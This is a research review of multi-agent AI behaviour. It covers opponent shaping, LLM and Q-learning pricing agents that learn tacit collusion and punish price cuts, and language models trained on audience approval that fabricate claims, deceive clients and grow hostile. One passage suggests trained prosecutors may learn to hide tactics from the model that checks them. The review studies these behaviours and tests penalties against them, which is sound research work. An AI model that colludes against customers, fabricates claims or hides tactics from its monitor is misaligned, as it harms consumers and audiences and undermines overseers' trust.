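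Gemma 2 9B is small and old, so we can learn little about current models from these scores, but the design of the test is more useful. In "resident" scenarios, most players are copies of the agent being tested and a few are outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent joins a group made up mostly of outsiders. Suppose an agent earns 3 with a copy of itself and 1 with an outsider, and everyone in a group of ten plays everyone else. The agent averages 2.8 when its partners are eight copies and one outsider, but 1 when all nine are outsiders. Testing it only with copies would not measure how much worse it does with outsiders.

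Trained agents should be tested against players they didn't train with, including fixed players, agents from separate training runs and agents that keep learning during the test. For example, ShapeLLM's shaper should face a new naive learner. Agents from the mixed pool should face unfamiliar extortioners to see whether they still cooperate and on what terms.

### Shaping and manipulation

The ShapeLLM results make it hard to tell helpful influence from manipulation by the training method alone. One shaper learned to exploit its opponent, and after a single payoff was changed, another trained with the same algorithm learned to cooperate. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that agents which learn from their interactions could be exploited by opponents that have no access to them. They also point out that shaping can lead both players out of a bad equilibrium, as it did in the stag hunt.

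Freezing a model's weights would stop an opponent from influencing its training, but it is not a complete defense. The agent whose weights Weis and colleagues froze could still be extorted because it adapted within each game. Current language models also adapt within a conversation, though nobody has shown that they can be extorted in this way.

People also adapt to the other player. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained networks to steer a model of human decision-making, then tested them on real people. In a repeated trust game, a network rewarded for its own profit built up trust and then betrayed it, while another rewarded for fairness led people to more equal outcomes. As in ShapeLLM, the reward determined how the agent used its influence.

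Language could make such influence stronger. ShapeLLM's agents could only choose moves, but *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) directly targets the other player's beliefs. Its method improved behavior in simple mixed-motive tests but was less reliable in hidden-role games. Avoiding shaping algorithms wouldn't remove the risk, because the small model that misled GPT-OSS-120B about the rules of rock-paper-scissors learned to do so with ordinary GRPO.

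One practical check is to compare what the co-player earns with and without the shaper. In the stag hunt, its average rose from 1.30 to 3.96 with the shaper. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma it fell from 1.00 to 0.10, and in chicken from 2.00 to 1.01. Meulemans and colleagues report a less clear case, from a game in which apples grow faster when someone cleans a river. Their agents got naive learners to do an unfairly large share of the cleaning, yet the naive learners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

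A learner can also protect itself by changing strategy whenever it earns less than it could guarantee on its own. This rule would have exposed the exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where always defecting guarantees 1, and in matching pennies, where an even mix guarantees an average of 0. It wouldn't help in chicken, where swerving guarantees only 1, or against the extortioner in the earlier example, whose co-player earns 0.43 but could guarantee itself only 0.

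## Pricing agents and whether anyone enforces a cartel

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma affects only the players, but when two firms cooperate by keeping their prices high, their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion if the firms never agree on a price and each only responds to what the other does. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not cover pricing agents that learn to collude this way on their own.

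### The pricing game

Most of the research uses a game in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period, both set a price at the same time, then see both prices and their own sales. The share of customers who buy from firm i is

qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Each firm's profit is (pᵢ − 1) · qᵢ.

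If both firms care only about current profit, the Nash equilibrium is for each to charge 1.473, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925, the monopoly price. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each firm's profit by 51% and increases the share of customers who buy nothing from 6% to 27%. Researchers often report prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

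When two firms both charge 1.925, each has a reason to cheat. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other keeps its price at 1.925, the first firm's profit for that period rises by 22% and the other's falls by 41%. A cartel can last only if its members make cheating unprofitable, usually by cutting their own prices in return. For example, if a firm answered any cut by charging 1.473 forever, cheating would be profitable only for a rival that valued profit in the next period at less than 39% of the same profit now.

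High prices alone don't show that either firm would punish a price cut. Both firms might have misjudged demand, or they might never have tried lower prices. A firm that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival either, because its own most profitable price falls when the rival's price does. In this game, a firm that maximises only current profit lowers its price by roughly 0.4 times the rival's cut, so a response counts as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that.

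### The dispute over Q-learning agents

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of tabular Q-learners on this game. Each learner keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price after every possible pair of previous prices, and it tries random prices less often as training goes on. The pairs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish cheating.

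Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of them. They nevertheless reject the conclusion, for four main reasons:

- A forced price rise led the other agent to lower its price too, in 960 pairs.
- In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point, so their return after a cut is not specific to cheating.
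- An agent that planned its best series of prices against its partner's fixed strategy could earn 17.5% more on average.
- When agents from different training runs played each other without further learning, the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

The second argument is weak, because a firm that punished briefly and then forgave would also bring prices back from any starting point. The third is the most serious. In all but one pair, at least one agent could have gained by changing its strategy, so these pairs were not at an equilibrium. The agents deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts. Prices stay high partly because neither agent tries anything else by the end of training.

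### Copying a market to test it

Language models can set high prices without any training on the game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and had them set prices for 300 periods. Prices rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt changed how far they rose. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and each firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price.

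Such a tendency can also appear without punishment. In Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, a gpt-oss-20b model told to consider only current profit showed it twice as strongly as GPT-4 had. Their study therefore tests punishment directly:

1. Save a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and make a copy.
2. In the copy, force one firm to cut its price for one period.
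3. Let both versions continue with the same random seeds.
4. Divide the difference between the rival's prices in the two versions by the size of the cut.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the test forces one to charge 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, its response is 0.18/0.18 = 1, a full match. The cut raises the first firm's profit by 12% for one period. If the firm then returns to 1.81 as the rival drops to 1.63, it loses 30% of its profit in that period. Matching therefore makes this cut unprofitable, whereas the first firm would keep the gain if the rival ignored the cut.

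Tran and Yu count a response to a price cut as enforcement if it is larger than a profit-maximising firm's response and the original cut is unprofitable, whatever rule produces the response. Q-learners meet this standard in the pricing game. They responded with price cuts 1.3 times as large as the original cut, which lost money. This is compatible with the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who require that even the best-planned deviation be unprofitable.

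### The training rival determines what a model learns

Tran and Yu mainly trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with GRPO. The model played 16-period games in groups of eight that shared the same random draws. The algorithm credited each price with that period's profit plus later profits, discounted by 10% per period. Before training, the model charged more than seven times its cost and earned 13% of the competitive profit.

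They trained some copies by self-play and others against two scripted rivals:

- The tit-for-tat rival opened at the monopoly price, then charged whatever the model had charged in the previous period.
- The cheater normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it cut its price by 10% to 25% about half the time.

The next table shows results for each trained model playing against a copy of itself, using the first training run of each kind. The last column is the gain from a 10% price cut over nine periods, in units of one period's competitive profit.

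| Trained against | Usual price | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. This markup is close to the competitive one only because of the units. When the researchers multiplied all the money amounts by ten, the model still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73.

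The model learned to keep its price high against a tit-for-tat rival, because the rival matched any cut one period later. But the rival never cut first, so the model could not learn how to respond to a cut. In all three training runs, when the model played a copy of itself, either firm could have cut its price and kept the gain.

The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price. After cutting its price, typically to about 1.59, the cheater often went back to 1.925. A model that copied the cut was then undercutting the cheater and winning its customers. Training therefore rewarded copying because it exploited the cheater, not because it deterred cheating. When two copies of the model play each other, the same rule punishes price cuts. Advantage Alignment produced similar reciprocity in social dilemmas by adding a term to the training formula, but here ordinary GRPO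 was enough because the model trained against this rival.

Models trained against tit-for-tat charge the same price as models trained against the cheater and earn nearly the same profit, so a regulator could not tell them apart from prices and profits alone. Only forcing a price cut shows that the cheater-trained pair enforces its high price and the tit-for-tat-trained pair does not. When one model of each kind played together, the cheater-trained model again matched its rival's forced cut in full, while the tit-for-tat-trained model did not respond to one.

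### How much the copying enforces

The researchers trained nine models against the cheater. Copies of seven held a high price, but cutting the price by 10% lost money against only four of those seven, and barely lost money against two of the four. Copies of the remaining two models undercut each other until they charged about their cost or less. Four out of nine is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

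The result also depends on how long the test lasts. If two copies take turns charging the lower price, the firm that cut first has the lower price in five of the nine periods, gaining 0.395 each time, and the higher price in the other four, losing 0.434 each time. After discounting, the cut earns that firm 0.20 over nine periods, but would cost it 0.18 if the alternation continued forever. A longer test might therefore count more of the pairs as enforcers.

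Matching a rival's price cuts deters only large cuts. The pairs charge 2.00, slightly more than the monopoly price, so both firms earn more if both lower their prices a little. Cuts of 2% or 5% therefore tend to raise a firm's profit even when the rival matches them, while cuts of 20% reduce it. The pairs are not at a Nash equilibrium, since either firm could gain by cutting its price slightly.

Further self-play didn't strengthen the enforcement. After 50 more updates, one pair still charged 2.00 and matched cuts immediately, but this response faded sooner and a 10% cut became slightly profitable. The copies never cheated during this training, so they received no reward for punishing.

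### The price war that training never found

None of the nine models learned to hold the monopoly price and answer each of the cheater's cuts with a price war, though this would have earned about 5% more over a game than matching the cuts. A price war meant charging at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price. Each war cost the model 27% of a period's competitive profit, but the cheater then stopped cheating for ten periods.

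GRPO can reinforce only responses that the model samples. In each training run, the model responded to a price cut about 40,000 times but started a price war only 5 to 23 times. Suppose seven of eight samples match a cut, and the eighth starts a war that earns 1 unit more in the long run. The group's average rises by 0.125, so the war gets an advantage of +0.875 before scaling and each match gets −0.125. One such sample would push the model clearly towards war. But if all eight samples match the cut, every advantage is 0. Even at the highest observed rate, only about one group in 200 would contain a war.

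Matching is easier to discover because the rival's last price appears in the prompt, while the war price does not. When the researchers added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, most of the trained models opened at exactly that price. But they charged it without provocation and did not use it in response to cheating.

Several other changes failed to solve the problem:

- PPO, which can learn even when all the samples agree, produced the same copying rule. It tried the war only 11 to 24 times in about 30,000 answers.
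- Larger untrained models did not try the war more often. Four Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters did so twice in 31,543 answers.
- In a variant with a cheaper war, a stronger bonus for varied answers raised the share of wars to 1.9%, but the model did not adopt them, and its answers eventually became unreadable.
- Against a rival that cheated more often and more deeply, war would have earned 19% more than any alternative. The model gave up on high prices and charged the competitive price.

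Tabular Q-learners did find the price war, because they start by trying every price at random. After three million periods against the cheater, about 30 times as much experience as the language models had, 49 of 50 Q-learners used the price war in at least a tenth of their responses. With roughly the same amount of experience as the language models, only one in 50 used it at all.

### Forcing the war into training

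To test this explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of each model's responses to a price cut with a price war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. All four models learned to respond with price wars, which by the end of training made up 30% to 58% of the responses they chose themselves. In the first run, the cheater cut its price 2.4 times per game instead of 6.8, and the model's profit rose from 1.30 to 1.40 times the competitive level.

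The model learned to punish cheating only when the training update included the forced price wars. When the cheater faced these wars but the update excluded them, the model learned only to match price cuts. When the researchers forced the same low price at times when no one had cut prices, the model sometimes charged it unprovoked but rarely in response to cheating.

In three of the four runs, the new behavior was tied to the conditions in which the model had practised it. Two models retaliated mainly after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater's cuts had started. The third retaliated only early in a game, which it could tell from the period number in the prompt. Copies of these three models settled at 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. At that price they only matched a 10% cut, so the cut was profitable. Copies of the fourth model retaliated at 2.00 too, and every cut the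 researchers tested against them lost money.

A stronger threat can also make copies of an agent undercut each other. In a run with three forced price wars per 100 answers, copies gradually lowered their prices from 2.00, and the price fell to zero in 38 of 40 sessions. Customers benefit from this in the short run, but no developer would want to deploy such an agent.

### Limits, and the second market

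The trained models had only 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and wrote short answers without extended reasoning. A larger model that worked out a deterrent price before answering might learn to start a price war without help. The cheater also stopped only if the price was low enough, so a price slightly above that level brought no benefit. A rival that became gradually more cautious might have made the price war easier to learn. Among the other models trained against the cheater, copies of three out of nine enforced a high price.

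The study covered only one other market, in which two traders know an asset's value and a market maker sets the price from all the orders. Larger orders move the price against the traders, so a cartel would trade less than competitors would. In self-play, Qwen3-0.6B learned to order as many units as the number given for the asset's value. With a lot of random trading by others, this earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. With half as much random trading, a separately trained model learned the same habit and earned only 0.30 times the competitive profit. Neither model reacted to its rival, so the first one's profit was close to a cartel's only by coincidence.

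The researchers also tested nine models in the pricing game with prompting alone. Only GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort punished price cuts. It fully matched a 10% cut, and its notes often contained instructions to do so, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate.

### Markets with different models

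Competing firms may buy their agents from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four inexpensive models in markets with four firms. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit they captured, and the number of runs, out of 20, in which prices settled.

| Firms in the market | Share of the gap, % | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 | 19 |
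| Four Gemini | 72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 20 |
| One of each | 2 | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because its average price, 2.62, was so far above this market's monopoly price of 2.05 that the firms lost too many customers.

Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion in general, though the market with one of each model did worse than the average single-model market. That difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. In the mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took its customers.

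The models also showed little sign of enforcing a cartel. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, although every firm would have earned more by charging less. High prices in these markets seem to come largely from the price each model starts at and when it stops adjusting.

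How a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper firm wins every customer. Most standard learning algorithms, including PPO, ended with prices near cost. Language models that chose one price each period from the full price history could keep prices high. Models that updated a mix of prices only every 25 periods, from a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price when they played copies of themselves. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

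### Reducing collusion

Telling agents not to collude seems to have a limited effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three measures on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. Without them, the price index averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from profits lowered it to 0.08, close to the competitive price.

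The deduction works like a fine that grows with the harm. A firm's profit after the deduction is

π − φ · X

where X is its accumulated overcharging and φ is the chance that a regulator detects it, which rises with the market price. The agents didn't know this formula and saw only the resulting profits.

Adding a third seller with random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect. The language models' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38. Some of this drop is the normal effect of adding a competitor. Each measure had only seven runs per prompt, so the exact figures are uncertain.

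*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between banning collusion and penalizing it in markets where firms choose quantities instead of prices. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. An outside system that checked public market data and imposed penalties reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition.

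Both projects used prompted models, so they don't show what would happen if the penalties were part of the training reward. They also measured market outcomes without forcing a firm to cheat, so we can't tell whether a penalty stopped agents from enforcing high prices or only changed a habit.

That difference affects which remedies will last. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that changing which agents face each other would break up coordination between Q-learners, at least until they had learned again with their new partners. A new competitor may not stop an agent that has learned to punish price cuts from enforcing a high price. The model trained against the cheater matched cuts even when its rival had been trained differently.

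## Competing for customers, voters and attention

In the pricing markets, a formula calculated profits from prices. When sellers compete with words, the reward depends on which text an audience prefers, and the audience may not know which text is true. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that language models trained on such preferences usually made more misleading or inflammatory claims afterwards. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on how competition can push everyone to give up things they value.

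### Three contests for an audience

The model writes one paragraph in each contest:

- In sales, it writes a pitch based on an Amazon description of an electronic product.
- In elections, it writes a campaign speech based on a US congressional candidate's biography.
- On social media, it writes a post based on a news article and tries to get the most likes.

All three prompts tell the model to stay faithful to the source. Each contest uses 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

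GPT-4o mini plays an audience of 20 characters, each described by a short biography. Some are film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads two texts, writes down its thoughts and picks one. It doesn't see the source, so it can't tell an invented product feature from a real one.

### How winning texts become training data

For each source, the model writes two texts, each with some reasoning beforehand. The audience votes, and the model then trains to imitate the winning text and its reasoning. This is rejection fine-tuning, which minimises

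L = −log π(winning text | source)

A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the 20 characters thought of both texts.

Neither method is the kind of policy-gradient training used in most of the earlier cases. With two samples, GRPO would give the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, then draw new samples from the updated model. Rejection fine-tuning discards the loser and trains the model to imitate winning texts that it wrote before training. The model therefore can't try new tactics during training and build on those that win, and it never trains against an improving rival.

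Selection has a limited effect because each contest has two entries and one winner. A type of text can therefore be at most twice as common among the winners as among all entries. If 2% of the model's posts contain an invented number, at most 4% of the winning posts do.

### What the headline figures compare

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior.

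These figures mix two kinds of percentage. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of choices against its untrained version. The harm figures are relative increases over rates that were mostly small. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

Most of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. In the table, RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB stands for text feedback. The models are Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

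| Contest and run | Win rate, % | Type of harm | Before, % | After, % | Relative change, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama RFT | 56.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | +5.7 |
| Sales, Llama TFB | 55.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.60 | +14.0 |
| Elections, Llama TFB | 54.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | +26.2 |
| Elections, Llama TFB | 54.9 | Populism | 23.02 | 24.97 | +8.5 |
| Elections, Qwen RFT | 52.4 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | +22.3 |
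| Elections, Qwen RFT | 52.4 | Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | +12.5 |
| Social media, Qwen TFB | 57.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | +188.6 |
| Social media, Qwen TFB | 57.5 | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.86 | +16.3 |

Only the social media figures come from a single run. Llama produced the 4.9% gain in votes, but the increases in disinformation and populism reported with it came from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points.

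The rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to be chance. The increase in misrepresentation could easily be chance, as could the increase in election disinformation in either run. But harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of harm, which is hard to attribute to chance. Both exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the trained models won more often.

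El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose in every run. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The smaller increases in misrepresentation in sales pitches and in populism are therefore more consistent than the 188.6% figure.

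### How GPT-4o counted misstatements

GPT-4o checked each text by answering a yes-or-no question. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained numbers that were not in the source. This check catches a post that changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80, but it misses invented quotations and counts correct numbers from outside the source as disinformation. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice. One trained model's pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. For populism, the question was whether the text used phrases such as "take back", which are a matter of style and need not be false.

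GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 texts for each of these measures. That sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would exceed some of the rates being measured.

### Whether rivalry causes the misstatements

The model's prompt doesn't mention a rival, and both texts come from the same model, so they compete only in the vote. If a shopper would rate an honest pitch 6 out of 10 and one with an invented feature 7 out of 10, the second pitch does better whether the shopper compares the two or rates each separately. Training on approval alone could therefore have much the same effect.

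Competition could still make things worse, because a small advantage in appeal can win the whole sale. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulates recommendation platforms that present products in different ways. When platforms with different styles offered the same item and the user's agent ranked it first, only the presentation could decide which platform won, and the exaggerated version won 79.7% of the time.

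Two controls would help to separate these explanations:

1. **Approval without a contest.** The audience would rate each text alone, and the model would train on the better-rated half. If misstatements rose as much as before, a contest would not be necessary.
2. **Fine-tuning without approval.** The model would train on texts chosen at random. If misstatements still rose, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

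Nobody appears to have run either control on these three contests. The second control matters because some results don't fit the idea that misstatements help a model win. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by only 0.08 points, but misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. On social media, the same method multiplied Qwen's disinformation by 2.4, but selection alone could at most double it. The excess could be chance, or fine-tuning may have changed the model in some other way.

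The closest training experiment to the first control comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained Qwen3 models as prosecutors in historical London trials. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a simulated juror, with no defence lawyer. GRPO rewarded it for the change in the juror's belief:

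r = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 · format score

With a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, the 4-billion-parameter model shifted the juror's belief by an average of 0.86 after training, up from 0.49 before. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which weren't part of their training.

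Even without a rival, rewarding approval can therefore be enough to teach fabrication, much as debaters learn to exploit a judge. The experiment doesn't show whether a rival would make the fabrication worse, because no version included a defence lawyer.

Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims as false, even when asked about them outside the trial. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger belief shifts, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication.

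### Rivalry through prompts and reflection

Other studies put models in competition without changing their weights. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its actual abilities. GPT-4o plays the client, and a second copy of it sees the profiles and counts false claims. After a session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions once.

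When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before reflection and 90% to 98% afterwards. GPT-5's share of turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. The agents clearly became more deceptive, but the share of sessions with a falsehood had little room to rise. GPT-5's much larger increase in wins may come partly from learning what the client wanted.

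Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few agents playing differently could not do better and spread. A single rewrite can't establish that. Agents guided towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every contest with that guidance. But it still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided reflection, so this wasn't a test of honest bidding. The study also had no condition without a rival.

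*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had four leading models discuss the same tasks with and without a prompt saying that only one could win and the loser would be removed from the platform. A model scored their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. On persuasive essays, this hostility score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 with the prompt, and the factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with a definite answer, the hostility score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19.

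The prompt introduced a rival and a threat of removal together, so either could have caused the change. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar threat without rivals. Agents chose memes to post and were told they had to earn enough approval to stay in the market. These instructions raised the share of harmful choices in all ten models, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The elimination rule had a larger effect than the reward or the threatening language. When agents competed in tournaments, the less harmful ones finished higher overall. The threat of removal may therefore explain some of the hostility that Ma and colleagues attribute to competition.

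### More false messages among allies

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that agents with aligned goals deceived more often than competing agents. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources and talked freely, and no prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Agents with aligned goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for groups with mixed goals.

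Competitive agents also talked less and hoarded more. If aligned agents used 90 of 100 chances to speak and competitive agents used 40, then at these rates aligned agents would send about 26 deceptive messages and competitive agents about 9. The gap is therefore larger per chance to speak than per message.

However, the competitive agents had about four rounds of planned deception for every impulsive one, while the ratio was reversed for aligned agents. In most of the planned rounds, the agents withheld information rather than sending a deceptive message.

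Agents with shared goals can therefore still be dishonest, and competition doesn't always lead to more false statements. It may instead make deception more deliberate and harder to see. The checks used by El and Zou and by Ying and colleagues cover only what an agent writes, so they would miss a competitor that gains by staying silent. The ICML result comes from one model in one simulated world, and the agents weren't trained on the outcomes, so it doesn't show what agents would learn from competitive training.

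### Penalties for false claims

El and Zou leave remedies to future work, but Wei and colleagues tested several on their prosecutors. Explaining which tactics were unacceptable and training on honest examples helped at first, but the effect weakened once the model was trained to persuade. Teaching the model to recognize fabrications made it almost perfect at recognizing them but hardly changed its behavior.

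A penalty in the reward worked better. A second model checked each trial for 11 unacceptable tactics and deducted 0.3 for each one used. This reduced the number of these tactics per trial by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Starting with honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72% and 60%.

The penalty also made the models less persuasive. Training with the penalty but without the honest examples improved the smaller model's belief shift by about 27%. Training without the penalty had improved it by about 76%, though from a slightly different starting prompt.

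The penalty deducts 0.3, so a prosecutor still gains from a fabrication that raises the juror's belief by 0.4. The deduction is the same for one false claim as for six, so it gives the prosecutor no reason to stop after the first. This may help explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to hide tactics from it.

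A real marketplace often can't check whether a claim is true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that competing merchant agents fabricated product attributes in 63% to 80% of listings despite an instruction to be honest. Their remedy uses customer complaints to lower a seller's reputation by

P = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Complaint rates below the threshold τ, about 0.075, carry no penalty, to allow for the mistaken complaints that honest sellers receive. With λ at 3.6, a complaint rate of 5% therefore brings no penalty, while a rate of 20% brings a penalty of 0.575c for a seller with a perfect reputation and 0.35c for one with a reputation of 0.5. Trusted sellers face the larger penalty because customers are assumed to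 scrutinise them less.

The merchants lied freely when there was no penalty, and much less when lying reduced their sales. Yang and colleagues got this response by adding a note, after each fall in reputation, telling the agent to reconsider what it was doing. Without such a reminder, agents may not connect a penalty with its cause. In *MemeEconomy*, agents kept choosing harmful memes at high rates after moderators removed one.

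Sellers can also back a claim with a deposit, which they lose if a buyer proves the claim false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that these deposits reduced deception among GPT-4o sellers compared with ratings alone. Suppose a product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make well or $2 to make badly. An honest seller earns $4 per sale. A seller who passes off the bad version as good earns $8, but loses $2 overall if a successful challenge takes a $10 deposit. Lying is then more profitable on average only if buyers successfully challenge fewer than 40% of such sales.

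The merchants in both marketplace studies responded to penalties through their prompts and memory. Only Wei and colleagues made their remedy part of a training reward, and the prosecutors in their study had no rival. None of these studies tested whether a penalty would remain effective in training against a competitor that keeps winning with false claims.
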